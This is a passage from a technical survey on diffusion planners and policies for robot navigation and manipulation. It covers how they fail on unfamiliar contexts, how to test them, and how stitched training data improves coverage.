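Direct evidence from trajectories is thin. *DUO* (2026), a paper on detecting out-of-distribution inputs, reports one small experiment on the trained Diffuser networks released by Janner and colleagues. It scored each trajectory by combining how badly the network reconstructed it from a noisy copy with how sensitive one of the network's internal layers was. The score separated trajectories produced by random actions from familiar ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC between 0.997 and 1.000. (AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar example scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The score did little better than guessing when the "unfamiliar" trajectories came from a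 half-trained controller and the network had learned from that controller's whole training history, which contains similar behaviour.

So a planner's denoiser responds differently to trajectories that are very unlike its training data. But the experiment used existing trajectories and did not test whether plans become worse. A more direct test would run one planner in familiar and unfamiliar contexts, record $r_\star$ and the denoiser's error at each step, and check how they relate to whether the finished plan hits a wall.

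## Testing for the failure in navigation and manipulation

The test tasks in Maze2D resemble its recorded trajectories, so a test for out-of-distribution failure has to control what the training data contain. It also has to examine the plans before a robot executes them, because even on harder benchmarks the score usually depends on a low-level controller and repeated replanning as well as the plans.

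### A test procedure

The same procedure works for a robot in a maze and for an arm at a table:

1. Pick one kind of unfamiliarity, for example new start-goal pairings among familiar states, and keep everything else fixed.
2. Remove the recordings that would make those contexts familiar, and train the planner on the rest. Train a second planner after removing the same number of recordings at random. Otherwise the test can't separate the effect of missing routes from the effect of having less data.
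3. Generate many plans for each context, including some familiar contexts. Check every plan for collisions, for violations of the dynamics and for whether it does what the context required.
4. Execute the plans, first without replanning and then with it, and report both success rates.
5. Run a trivial method on the same contexts, such as a straight line to the goal or a copy of the nearest recording.

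None of the studies in this section does all of this, but each covers part of it.

*Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) has a good protocol for testing planners in new scenes. It uses 100 mazes that were absent from training, with 20 start-goal pairs in each, and allows one generated trajectory per pair, so a method can't gain by picking the best of several. A run succeeds only if the robot reaches the goal without hitting anything. The 2,000 problems are not fully independent, because those in the same maze share its difficulties. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points if all the problems are independent, and 5 points if all 20 runs in each maze succeed or fail together.

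The collision check in that protocol covers the executed waypoints and points spaced 0.05 units apart between them. Checks on plans also need to cover the points between states. In the two-corridor example from the previous section, the plan (−1, 1, 1) jumps through a wall, but all three of its states are in open corridors, so a checker that tested only the states would accept it.

To test longer routes, *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (2026) adds 20 start-goal pairs per maze to OGBench's five official ones. The shortest path between each added pair is at least 20 maze cells. The robot gets 5,000 time steps instead of 1,000, because some runs would otherwise fail only for lack of time.

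Small changes in protocol also matter. OGBench normally varies the start and goal at random from run to run. *Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for System 2 Planning* (2025) partly removed this variation, and *Diffusion ReRoll* (2026) restored it, so scores from the two protocols aren't directly comparable. With only five start-goal pairs per maze, a planner tested without the variation could do well or badly because of a few particular positions.

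### Withholding the goal

*Trajectory Planning without Trajectory Data* (Yong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly tests unfamiliar start-goal pairings. It compares Diffuser trained on the full Maze2D data with a version trained without the trajectories that reach the region around the test goal. The restricted training data still included the goal states, but never at the end of a trajectory.

| Maze | All trajectories | Goal withheld |
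| --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 120.5 | 52.7 |
| Large | 120.4 | 42.0 |

The score fell by 56% in the medium maze and by 65% in the large one. The training data contained the states the planner needed, so the problem was combining them into a trajectory. This is strong evidence that Diffuser's usual Maze2D score depends on training data that includes routes to the test goal.

The restricted planner's mistake is harder to identify, because different failures can produce the same average score. Maze2D gives a reward of 1 for every time step that the ball spends at the goal, and an episode in the medium maze lasts 600 steps. Suppose the reference controller earns 300 and random actions earn nothing. A planner that arrives late in every episode because its route is too long, and earns 158, scores about 53. A planner that earns 361 in 44% of episodes and nothing in the others also scores about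 53, even though it fails more often than it succeeds.

The controller affects the score too. In *Planning Using Schrödinger Bridge Diffusion Models* (2024), the planner generates a trajectory once and a separate waypoint controller drives the ball along it. The controller might get the ball around a corner that the plan clips, letting a flawed plan score well, or it might fall behind and give a good plan a bad score.

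Yong and colleagues don't include a control with the same number of trajectories removed at random, so part of the drop could come from having less data. That part is probably small because the Maze2D recordings cover the maze thoroughly, but nobody has measured it. They also used the restricted Diffuser as a baseline for their own planner, which learns from single states. Repeat tests should apply the exclusion rule to training windows as well as whole recordings, since a window can end at any state along a recording.

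A second experiment in the same paper shows why a test needs a trivial baseline. Two simulated arms with seven joints each had to reach their goals without hitting obstacles or each other. Here Yong and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if a single generated path reached the goal without a collision. Diffuser had full trajectory data for each scene.

| Scene | Straight line | Diffuser |
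| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven small obstacles | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| Five small obstacles | 14.5% | 29.0% |
| Five larger obstacles | 26.5% | 45.5% |

In the first scene, Diffuser did slightly worse than following a straight line from start to goal. Someone who tested it there only on unfamiliar goals and found a 20% success rate might have blamed those goals for a failure that was present even without them.

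### Short recordings in larger mazes

OGBench's "Stitch" datasets are designed to exclude long routes. Each maze has 5,000 recordings of 200 time steps, but a planner may have to join up to eight segments to complete a test route. In the stitching paper by Lee and Choi, Hierarchical Diffuser steers a point to the goal in 24% of episodes in the medium maze, 17% in the large maze and 0% in the giant maze. These figures are averages over five training runs, with 50 episodes per start-goal pair.

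They also tested a simulated four-legged robot. Its results are surprising compared with those for the point, which is much easier to control. The table includes published scores for each type of low-level controller they paired with the planner, running on its own.

| Robot | Maze | Controller alone | With Hierarchical Diffuser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point | Medium | 21% | 24% |
| Point | Large | 31% | 17% |
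| Point | Giant | 0% | 0% |
| Four-legged | Medium | 53% | 71% |
| Four-legged | Large | 11% | 36% |
| Four-legged | Giant | 0% | 0% |

The planner works mainly with the robot's position, so the plans for the two robots should be fairly similar. The four-legged robot's higher scores probably come from its different controller. In the large maze, the point robot did better without a planner, which suggests that the planner's intermediate goals were often worse than the controller's own choices. One can't tell from a success rate of 17% how many plans were feasible.

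The test also changes two things at once, because the start-goal pairings are new and the routes are longer than any recording. On the Stitch data, Lee and Choi set the planner's horizon to 101 time steps, half the length of one recording, so a single plan would have to fit a route of up to eight segments into those steps. When they later trained the planner on longer, artificially joined trajectories, they raised the horizon to 501 or 1,001 steps. Comparing the two therefore measures the combined effect of better coverage and a longer horizon. To separate these effects, one could train the planner on long recordings that cover only part of the maze, then test it on routes of familiar length in the rest of the maze.

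### Success rates with and without replanning

Replanning gives the robot another chance after a bad plan, so it can make a planner look more reliable than its individual plans are. Lee and Choi report scores with and without replanning for Compositional Diffuser, another group's earlier planner that joins several short plans into a long one. In the giant maze, replanning raised its success rate from 53% to 68% for a point robot and from 27% to 65% for a four-legged one. The scores with replanning, seen alone, would suggest that the planner worked about equally well for both robots.

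If each new plan had an independent 27% chance of working, and a bad plan never left the robot worse off, the robot would succeed within three attempts 61% of the time and within four 72% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent. The robot may have moved closer to the goal, which makes the next plan easier, or it may still be stuck against the same wall, in a situation its training data doesn't cover.

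Replanning doesn't always help. *Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion* tested Diffuser in OGBench mazes, using recordings of long routes. Neither replanning nor sampling many plans did better than the original Diffuser, even though the version that sampled many plans used about as many denoising steps as the paper's proposed tree search. In the examples shown, Diffuser's plans were already wrong before the robot moved. More attempts help most when bad plans are occasional, but add little when nearly every plan for a context is bad, which can easily happen when the context is unfamiliar.

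A closed-loop score is still the right measure of whether the whole system completes its task, but it is a poor guide when recovery is impossible. A robot that drives towards a wall can stop and try again, but an arm that has knocked over a glass cannot. The success rate of the first plan is the most important measure for tasks that allow no second attempt.

Results should also be separated by how the planner imposes the goal. *Diffusion ReRoll* evaluates planners separately under pinning and under guidance towards the goal with replanning. Diffuser even has to be trained differently for each, with both ends pinned in the first case and only the start in the second. A test that checks only whether the last planned state is the goal would favour pinning without showing that the route is feasible.

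### Counting plans that cross walls

The most direct test of a maze plan is to draw it on the map and see if it crosses a wall. In their projection paper, Lee and Choi automated this check for Diffuser. They picked start and goal positions at random, generated several plans for each pair, and marked the pair as failed if any plan crossed a wall.

In the large Maze2D maze, this test marked 50% of pairs with 10 plans per pair, 62% with 20 and 66% with 30, using the same planner each time. The rate rises because one bad plan is enough to mark a pair, and sampling more plans makes finding one more likely.

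If a pair produces a bad plan with probability $q$ and the samples are independent, the chance of marking it after $n$ plans is

$$P_n = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

Setting $P_{10} = 0.5$ gives $q = 0.067$, or about one bad plan in 15. If every pair had this risk, the rate would rise to 75% with 20 plans and 88% with 30. The measured rates rise much more slowly, so the risk must differ a lot between pairs.

A two-group model fits well. If 66% of pairs produce a bad plan 13% of the time and the other 34% never do, the model gives 50%, 62% and 65%, against the measured 50%, 62% and 66%. Other mixtures would also fit three numbers, but all must have an average risk of at least 6.7% per plan, compared with about 9% in the two-group model.

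The caption of Lee and Choi's main plot describes these figures as the fraction of trajectories that pass through walls, while their text describes the pair-marking rule. The text is almost certainly right, since a fraction of trajectories should not rise with the number of samples.

Which rate one should report depends on how the planner will be used:

- A robot that generates one plan and executes it needs the fraction of bad plans.
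- A robot that replans ten times during a run, and can't recover from a bad plan, needs something close to the pair-marking rate at $n = 10$.
- A robot that generates ten plans and has a reliable collision checker needs the chance that all ten are bad. With independent samples and $q = 0.13$, this is about one in 700 million.

The third figure depends heavily on independence and would be far too optimistic for a context where the data contain no valid route. Publishing the number of bad plans for each pair is therefore best, because readers can then calculate all three rates and see whether the failures cluster in a few places.

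Lee and Choi drew their pairs at random from a maze that the recordings cover well, so most of these contexts were probably familiar. The wall-crossing rate in that maze is a baseline, and the rate in an out-of-distribution test has to be higher before we can attribute the failure to unfamiliarity.

Wall crossings don't capture violations of the dynamics. For simulated walking robots, Lee and Choi used a different measure. They gave the simulator a planned state and action and compared its next state with the planned one:

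$$\text{Dynamic MSE} = \|f^*(s,a) - s'\|_2^2$$

Here $f^*$ is the true dynamics and $s'$ is the next state in the plan. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, Diffuser's error was 0.35 when it was trained on data from a half-trained controller and 0.71 when it was trained on data from that controller's whole training history. The measure adds up positions, angles and speeds in their own units, so it can be used to compare two planners on one robot, but its values aren't comparable across robots. It also requires a simulator or an accurate dynamics model, which may not be available for a real arm in a kitchen.

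### A cup-grasping policy that replays its recordings

In manipulation, a robot can carry out a feasible motion but close its gripper on empty air. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed tests that expose this kind of failure. They suspected that diffusion policies work like a lookup table, matching the current camera image to a training image and replaying the actions recorded with it.

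A standard diffusion policy learned to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, with the cup at evenly spaced positions around a workspace. A square in the middle was left empty. Each position had only one demonstration, so that the training data would not contain different ways of grasping the cup at the same position. The policy received images from a fixed camera and one on the robot's wrist.

To measure replay, He and colleagues compared each generated action sequence $\tau$ with the closest recorded sequence $\tau_{(1)}$ and the second closest $\tau_{(2)}$:

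$$\mathcal{S} = 1 - \frac{s(\tau, \tau_{(1)})}{s(\tau_{(1)}, \tau_{(2)})}$$

where $s$ is the average distance between matched points on two sequences. An exact replay scores 1, and a motion halfway between the two recordings scores 0.5. If the two recordings are 10 cm apart on average and the new motion is 0.5 cm from the closer one, the score is 0.95.

There were four kinds of test, and He and colleagues wrote down what a policy that generalised over actions should do in each:

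- **Cup between training positions.** The motion should be a blend of the nearby demonstrations.
- **Cup moved slowly across the empty square.** The motion should blend again, but get worse towards the middle.
- **Cup moved out of the fixed camera's view.** The motion should get steadily worse.
- **Cup at a training position, with distractions.** These included a roll of tape, a hammer, changed shadows, and pictures of a cat and a dog in place of the fixed camera's image. The motion should become less accurate, and erratic with the animal pictures.

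In every case, contrary to all of these predictions, the policy almost exactly replayed one of its training motions. When the cup stood between four training positions, the output closely matched the demonstration for one of them. With distractions present, the policy tended to repeat the same one or two motions, and it still produced a training motion when shown a cat or a dog.

In five of seven distraction tests, the policy replayed the correct demonstration for the cup's position, and in the other two it replayed a wrong one. The wrist camera may have helped, because the animal pictures replaced only the fixed camera's view.

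One would expect the ideal denoiser from the previous section to behave this way if it received the context as an input. The network's outputs look much the same as the ideal denoiser's would, but the experiment doesn't show that the network works in the same way.

Overfitting seems to be part of how the policy works at this scale. In a separate run, He and colleagues held out a third of the data and tracked the loss on it. That loss was lowest at around step 650, when the policy still reproduced its training actions badly. Stopping training there, the usual way to prevent overfitting, would have produced a policy that failed even in familiar situations.

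### How far the cup result extends

He and colleagues say that all their experiments used small datasets and larger ones might give different results. With one demonstration per position and wide gaps between positions, the policy also had little data from which to learn to blend. A small experiment in the same paper supports this reading. They trained a network with about 9.5 million parameters on points from the outline of a star. With 20 points, it reproduced only those points, and with 100,000 it drew the whole star. On an ellipse, the network still filled in stretches where the points happened to be close together, even with a small dataset.

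*DROM* (2026), a paper on a diffusion system with many manipulation skills, reports the opposite behaviour. In its test, objects are moved beyond the demonstrated workspace until the generated trajectories stop succeeding. For a bottle, the workspace could grow by 24% in each horizontal direction and by 8% vertically. The average vertical growth across objects was 6%. The demonstrations varied little in height because most objects rested on flat surfaces. The paper concludes that the model learned behaviours instead of memorising trajectories.

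The two results come from different measurements, so they are less contradictory than they look. He and colleagues measured how closely a motion matched a recording and made no claim about whether the motion was good. *DROM* measured success, and a replayed motion could still succeed if the gripper can tolerate a few centimetres of error. If a 40 cm workspace grows by 24%, each edge moves out by about 5 cm, so tolerance could explain some of the gain but probably not all of it. Running both measurements on the same policy would resolve the apparent contradiction.

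He et al. also built an explicit lookup table to see if it could replace the diffusion policy. An image encoder turns the two camera views, with or without the gripper's pose, into a short vector. The robot finds the most similar vector in the training data and executes the actions stored with it, or reports an unfamiliar input if nothing is similar enough. The table and the diffusion policy both succeeded every time on the 30 familiar cup positions. The table took about 0.009 seconds per decision and 45.5 MB of memory, compared with 2.65 seconds and 5.3 GB for the diffusion policy. Matching images by pixel similarity instead of by these vectors worked in only 63% of runs, so the learned encoder matters.

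Because a lookup table can match the diffusion policy's performance, it is a useful baseline for step 5 of the procedure. If a diffusion policy can't beat the table on unfamiliar contexts, its extra computation hasn't improved generalisation there. Matching performance doesn't prove that the policy works as a lookup table internally.

### Why a realism score accepts the wrong motion

Image researchers often measure whether generated samples look like real ones, and Lee and Choi applied one such measure to maze plans. The realism score gives every recording $\tau_{(n)}$ a radius $\rho_n$, the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the recordings. The score of a plan $\tau$ is

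$$R(\tau) = \max_n \frac{\rho_n}{\|\tau - \tau_{(n)}\|}$$

A value above 1 means that the plan is inside the radius of at least one recording. The cup policy would score very high because it replays a motion whose distance from some recording is nearly zero. The formula has no term for the context, so the score would be high whether the camera showed a cup or a cat.

The score can also miss infeasible plans. Suppose a plan with 256 time steps follows a recording exactly, except for four steps where it is one unit away from the recorded path and cuts through a wall. Its distance from the recording is $\sqrt{4 \times 1^2} = 2$. A safe route that runs half a unit to one side throughout has a distance of $\sqrt{256 \times 0.5^2} = 8$. With the same radius, the plan through the wall gets a realism score four times as high. In the large Maze2D maze, Lee and Choi measured an average score of 1.36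 for Diffuser, which is above 1, although Diffuser produced a wall-crossing plan within ten attempts for half of the start-goal pairs.

Replay is easy to spot if one changes the context gradually, as He and colleagues did with the moving cup. A policy that replays will repeat one motion for several cup positions and then switch abruptly to another, while one that adapts will shift its motion a little each time the cup moves. The same test works for a planner if one moves the goal in small steps and plots where the plans end.

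### Holding a box with two arms

Some tasks need more precision than a similarity score can measure. *How Well do Diffusion Policies Learn Kinematic Constraint Manifolds?* (Foland, Cohn and colleagues, 2025) studied two robot arms that lift a box from a table and place it on a shelf. Once both grippers hold the box, their position and orientation relative to each other must stay constant, or the box may fall. This restricts the valid joint angles to a thin curved set called the constraint manifold.

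They collected 200 demonstrations in simulation, using a control system that locked the grippers together to within $10^{-10}$ metres. They then made three noisier copies of the data, in which the grippers drifted relative to each other but still delivered the box. Training on 50, 100, 150 or 200 demonstrations at each of the four noise levels gave 16 policies, and each policy made 200 attempts.

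The measurements covered outcomes and constraint errors separately. An attempt could end with a full success, with a delivery after one gripper had lost its hold, with a dropped box, or with a failure to pick the box up. For the constraint, Foland and colleagues ignored where the arms actually went and examined the policy's predicted commands. If $p_0$ and $R_0$ are the relative position and orientation of the grippers at the latest observation, and $p_h$ and $R_h$ are those implied by the $h$-th predicted command, the errors are

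$$e_{\text{pos}} = \|p_h - p_0\|, \qquad e_{\text{rot}} = \arccos\left(\frac{\operatorname{tr}(R_0^\top R_h) - 1}{2}\right)$$

The table gives the average position error of the predictions in centimetres.

| Average error in the demonstrations | 50 demos | 100 demos | 150 demos | 200 demos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 cm | 1.38 | 1.32 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| 0.40 cm | 1.44 | 1.35 | 1.28 | 1.22 |
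| 1.01 cm | 1.61 | 1.36 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 2.02 cm | 1.74 | 1.48 | 1.44 | 1.30 |

Even with 200 perfect demonstrations, the predicted commands moved the grippers 1.22 cm and 1.80° out of place on average. Four times as much clean data reduced the position error by only 12%. The box started within a narrower range of positions in testing than in training, so these errors occurred in familiar situations. The curvature of the constraint manifold had almost no effect on the errors.

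The policy also doesn't seem to have replayed a clean demonstration exactly, since that would have kept the grippers almost perfectly aligned, apart from any tracking error in the arms. It may still have replayed one approximately. If neighbouring demonstrations were 10 cm apart, an error of 1.2 cm would give a similarity score of 0.88, so a policy can count as replaying by that measure and still be too inaccurate for a rigid two-handed grasp.

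A lower constraint error didn't always mean more task successes. The policy trained on 50 clean demonstrations had a larger position error than the one trained on 200 of the noisiest (1.38 cm against 1.30 cm), but it achieved more full successes, possibly because the error restarts from zero at each new observation. If the grippers drift apart slowly over the whole journey, each set of predictions contains only a small part of the drift. The noise that Foland and colleagues added was correlated over time, so it could have taught the policy to drift this way. Measuring the error from the initial grasp as well would show whether it did.

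They repeated the task on real arms with 100 demonstrations. The policy delivered the box in 73% of attempts, 60% with both grippers holding on and 13% with only one. It dropped the box in 8% and never picked it up in 19%. The predicted commands were off by 0.81 cm and 1.04° on average, but soft grippers and a strong grip absorbed much of the error. With stiff grippers or a fragile object, the same commands could cause damage that the 73% delivery rate doesn't measure.

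## Choosing training data that covers the task

More recordings help only if they add something the dataset lacks. Coverage is how much of the relevant set of states, transitions from one state to the next, or whole trajectories the training data contains. Yong and colleagues trained a Diffuser on data that included the right states but no routes to the test goal, and its score fell by more than half.

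### Counting states, moves and routes

In a maze of 50 cells with no loops, exactly one direct route connects any two cells. The maze is a tree, so it has 49 passages between neighbouring cells and 98 directed moves. The start and goal can be any two different cells, which gives 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs, each with its own route. Full coverage therefore means 50 states, 98 moves or 2,450 routes, depending on the unit being counted.

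One recording can cover every state and every move but still miss most direct routes. A robot that starts at a dead end and follows the left-hand wall goes through each passage once in each direction and returns to its start after 98 moves. If the maze has 16 dead ends, there are 16 × 15 = 240 direct routes from one dead end to another, and every other direct route is part of one of these. The recording contains only 16 of the 240, because the robot visits the dead ends in a fixed order.

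The length of the recordings matters as well as their number. In the simplest tree, a single corridor of 50 cells, two recordings that run the full length, one in each direction, contain all 2,450 routes. If no recording is longer than four moves, the recordings can contain at most 380 routes, or 16%, no matter how many there are.

Loops widen the gap between the number of moves and the number of routes. An open room of 7 × 7 cells has 168 directed moves but 575,780,564 routes from one corner to the opposite corner that don't revisit a cell. However, only 924 of those routes are as short as possible, and a planner needs only one good route for each pair of cells.

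Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, give formal versions of these ideas in a paper on reinforcement learning. Let $d^{\pi}$ be the probability of something under the behaviour one wants, and $d^{\text{off}}$ its probability in the recordings. The coverage coefficients for state-action pairs and for trajectories are the worst-case ratios

$$C_{\text{sa}} = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\text{off}}(s,a)}, \qquad C_{\text{traj}} = \max_{\tau}\frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{d^{\text{off}}(\tau)}$$

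with the first one taking the maximum over time steps too. Lower is better. $C_{\text{sa}}$ is never larger than $C_{\text{traj}}$, and the difference can be exponential in the length of the task. For example, suppose a path forks ten times, with the branches rejoining after each fork. The recordings choose left or right at random, and the task requires left every time. Then $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 2, because half the recordings go left at any given fork. $C_{\text{traj}}$ is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, because only one recording in 1,024 goes left at all ten.

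### Which coverage each design needs

Diffuser denoises a whole route at once, so it is safest to assume that its training data must contain a similar route for every start-goal pair it will face. A trained network can sometimes join recorded routes, but the experiment with the withheld goal shows that it doesn't do so reliably.

Collecting more data in the same way may never fill the gap. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with five states and two controllers that produce the recordings. One controller goes from state 2 to state 3 and the other from state 3 to state 4, but neither goes from 2 to 4, so even infinitely many recordings would not include one that does. Ghugare and colleagues then built datasets with such gaps and trained policies that take a goal or a target return as an input. The policies failed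 to stitch recordings together even with abundant data.

Their remedy was to relabel goals. If a recording heads for a goal $g$ and another recording passes close to $g$, a later state from the second recording becomes the new training goal. This improved performance by a factor of up to 2.5 across ten environments. However, *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) observes that such relabelling covers only one join. A test route in OGBench's "Stitch" mazes can require eight segments, which means seven joins.

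Other designs need less from the recordings because they do more of the work themselves:

| Design | What the data must contain | What the method must supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diffuser | A similar route for each start-goal pair | Small adjustments to familiar routes |
| Joining segments during sampling | Every local movement, in overlapping segments | The order of the segments and smooth joins, for every plan |
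| Stitching recordings before training | Every local movement | The joins, once, before training |
| Planning from states alone | Every region of valid states | The movements and the route |

Compositional Diffuser, the planner from *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025), uses the second design. *Marginal-Preserving Coupled Diffusion Composition for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) reports that planners of this type perform better than standard goal-reaching algorithms in OGBench's large and giant mazes.

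### How much data is enough

None of this work gives a number of recordings that would make a diffusion planner reliable. The closest result concerns policies that choose each action from the current state and a target return. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write $\alpha$ for the probability that a recording achieves the target return. Their bound on the error from having only $N$ recordings grows in proportion to

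$$\frac{H^2}{\alpha\,N^{1/4}}$$

where $H$ is the number of time steps. If good recordings become half as common, keeping the same guarantee takes 16 times as much data.

In their worst example, each unit of reward depends on an action taken only a tenth of the time in the recordings. The policy makes the right first choice only if its target return requires more than $H/2$ of these units in a single recording. Finding such a recording takes about $10^{H/2}$ attempts, or ten billion for a task of $H = 20$ steps. Dynamic programming does not need such a recording. It works out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, so the data only has to cover the individual transitions.

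A diffusion planner that conditions on a high return approximates a similar conditional distribution, so the same rarity probably limits it too. But the theorem doesn't cover diffusion planners, and its constants are too loose to calculate how many recordings to collect. Covering long routes by chance takes many recordings, so it is worth constructing them deliberately.

### Building long trajectories from short ones

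State-Covering Trajectory Stitching (SCoTS), Lee and Choi's reward-free method, builds long trajectories before the planner is trained. It repeatedly adds a short recorded segment to the end of a growing trajectory.

The first step is to learn which states are close to each other. Distance on the map is a poor guide, since two points on either side of a wall may be a hundred moves apart. Lee and Choi therefore train a network $\phi$ that turns each state into 32 numbers, so that the straight-line distance between two outputs approximates the smallest number of time steps between the states:

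$$\|\phi(s)-\phi(g)\|_2 \approx d^*(s,g)$$

For a recorded move from $s$ to $s'$ and some goal $g$, the training error is

$$u = \|\phi(s)-\phi(g)\|_2 - \left(1 + \gamma\,\|\bar\phi(s')-\bar\phi(g)\|_2\right)$$

Here $\bar\phi$ is a slowly changing copy of the network, which keeps training stable, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor close to 1. The bracket is the length of the route that takes the recorded move first. If $u$ is positive, the estimated distance is longer than this route, so the estimate must be too high. If $u$ is negative, the recorded move may have been a poor one. The loss therefore weights $u^2$ by 0.95 when $u$ is positive and by 0.05 when it is negative.

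Suppose $s'$ is 9 steps from the goal and $\gamma$ is 1, so the route through $s'$ takes 10 steps. An estimate of 12 gives a loss of 0.95 × 4 = 3.8, while an estimate of 8 gives 0.2. The estimates move towards the length of the shortest route that the recorded moves allow. This is a form of dynamic programming, so the shortest route can combine moves from different recordings.

The straight-line distances between states can't always match the number of steps between them exactly. For example, if three corridors meet at a junction, with each far end one step from the junction and two steps from the other ends, the junction would have to be the midpoint of all three pairs of ends, which is impossible. SCoTS mostly compares states that are close together, where these errors should matter less.

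The second step is retrieval. SCoTS starts a new trajectory with a random recorded segment and picks a random direction $z$ in the 32-dimensional space, keeping $z$ fixed for the whole trajectory. It then finds the ten recorded segments whose first states are closest to the trajectory's current end.

Next, it scores the ten candidates. The progress score measures how far segment $j$ travels in the chosen direction. The novelty score is the average distance from the segment's last state to its 30 nearest neighbours among the states that the trajectory has already visited:

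$$P_j = \langle \phi(\text{end}_j) - \phi(\text{start}_j),\, z\rangle, \qquad N_j = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{v\,\in\,\text{30 nearest}} \|\phi(\text{end}_j) - \phi(v)\|_2$$

SCoTS picks the segment with the highest total, $S_j = P_j + \beta N_j$, where Lee and Choi set $\beta$ to 2. For example, it picks a segment with a progress of 4 and a novelty of 8, which scores 20, over one with a progress of 10 and a novelty of 3, which scores 16. In the giant maze, setting $\beta$ to 0 produced trajectories that kept to clear directions but covered little of the maze. With a much higher $\beta$, the trajectories covered most of the maze, but those with different directions overlapped.

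The chosen segment starts near the end of the trajectory but not exactly there, so appending it would leave a jump. To avoid this, a separate diffusion model, the stitcher, generates 26 states that run from the last state of the trajectory to the last state of the segment. It does not use the rest of the segment. Lee and Choi found that the planned states at the joins deviated much less from the simulator's true dynamics with the stitcher than without it.

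Finally, an inverse dynamics model fills in the actions. For the large maze with the four-legged robot, Lee and Choi built 5,000 trajectories, each with 40 joins and roughly 1,000 steps, five times the length of the original recordings.

*Extendable Planning via Multiscale Diffusion* (2025) also lengthens trajectories before training, by joining the end of one to the beginning of another over several rounds. One version adds a segment of the original length each round, while the other joins trajectories that earlier rounds extended. If the second version doubles the length every round, it extends trajectories from 200 steps to 1,600 in three rounds instead of seven, but leaves fewer trajectories of intermediate length.

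### What the stitched data achieved

Lee and Choi trained Hierarchical Diffuser on the stitched trajectories and tested it on OGBench. The same planner had never succeeded in either giant maze when trained on the original "Stitch" recordings. The table compares its new success rates with those published for Compositional Diffuser.

| Robot | Maze | Compositional Diffuser | Stitched data | Stitched data, no replanning |
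| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point | Medium | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Point | Large | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Point | Giant | 68% | 100% | 89% |
| Four-legged | Medium | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| Four-legged | Large | 86% | 93% | 92% |
| Four-legged | Giant | 65% | 87% | 84% |

Without replanning, success in the giant maze fell by only 3 points for the four-legged robot and 11 for the point robot, so most of the first plans must have been usable.

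SCoTS also worked with poor recordings. OGBench's "Explore" data come from a four-legged robot that changes direction at random every ten steps and rarely travels more than three cells. SCoTS raised Hierarchical Diffuser's success rate on these data from 42% to 99% in the medium maze and from 13% to 98% in the large one. The recordings contained the local movements, though almost no purposeful behaviour.

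These results don't separate better coverage from the planner's longer horizon, but a second experiment gives some evidence on coverage. Lee and Choi gave the stitched trajectories to three goal-reaching algorithms that have no diffusion planner. They also tried SynthER, which uses a diffusion model to add individual synthetic transitions instead of trajectories. These are the average success rates over eight datasets:

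| Algorithm | Original data | Extra transitions | Stitched trajectories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCIQL | 12.6% | 13.9% | 20.7% |
| CRL | 8.4% | 8.1% | 27.9% |
| HIQL | 36.4% | 38.3% | 73.4% |

Extra transitions made almost no difference, while long trajectories doubled or tripled two of the three averages. This is surprising for GCIQL and HIQL, which use dynamic programming and should in principle need only transitions. In practice, it seems hard for networks to exploit transition coverage over long distances. Long trajectories didn't always help, and GCIQL's score for the point robot in the large maze fell from 31% to 26%.

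SCoTS adds about 9.25 hours of computing on one NVIDIA A10 graphics card: 1.5 for the embedding, 0.25 for the inverse dynamics model, 7 for the stitcher and 0.5 for the stitching itself. The planner and the low-level controller take 20.5 hours with or without it, so the total rises by 45%. Recording thousands of long routes with a robot would take much longer than the added computing.

### What stitching cannot create

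If no recording goes through a doorway, SCoTS has no segment that leads through it. The retrieval step always returns the ten nearest segments, however far away they begin, and no later step rejects a bad match. The stitcher then has to connect two states that no recording connects. The stitcher is also a diffusion model with a fixed start and end, so it may fail as the planner did in the two-corridor example and jump through the wall. The planner would then train on that jump as if it were a real movement.

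The embedding also can't represent one-way movements, such as a drop that a robot can go down but not up, because the distance from $\phi(s)$ to $\phi(g)$ is the same as the distance back. Lee and Choi say the method may work poorly for irreversible object manipulation and isolated regions. They tested it only in mazes, where nearly every movement can be reversed.

*NEEDLEWORK* (Ren, Hou and Song, 2026), a study of robot arms, suggests how much harm bad joins can do. Its system, NEEDLE, stitches camera recordings by searching for pairs of recorded observations where a short bridge would save time. For example, if a recording has 120 steps left, and a bridge of 8 steps leads to a point in another recording with 70 steps left, the bridge saves 42 steps. A diffusion model proposes actions for the bridge, and a second network, the verifier, predicts whether those actions will reach the target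 and after how many steps. NEEDLE keeps only the bridges that pass this check.

To measure the verifier's contribution, Ren and colleagues also trained policies on the same number of unchecked bridges. On a simulated task in which two arms pass an object between them, the success rate was 53.2% with verified bridges and 20.4% with unchecked ones. Across three tasks, only 61% to 78% of the bridges the verifier accepted ended within 5 cm of the target. Even so, policies trained on verified bridges succeeded 8.4 percentage points more often on average than a standard diffusion policy.

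On real robots, NEEDLE beat the best alternative by 24 points at folding sweaters and by 18 at putting dishes in a rack. With 50 attempts per policy, the standard error of such a difference is up to 10 points, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The gains were only 0 to 4 points on three simulated tasks, where near-optimal demonstrations left less to improve.

Ren and colleagues also used failed recordings, which many teams throw away. Failed attempts contain states that successful ones avoid, and training the policy on bridges from those states to successful recordings helped it recover more often. Short bridges may not work for joins that involve sustained contact or move objects a long way.

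### Planning through recorded states

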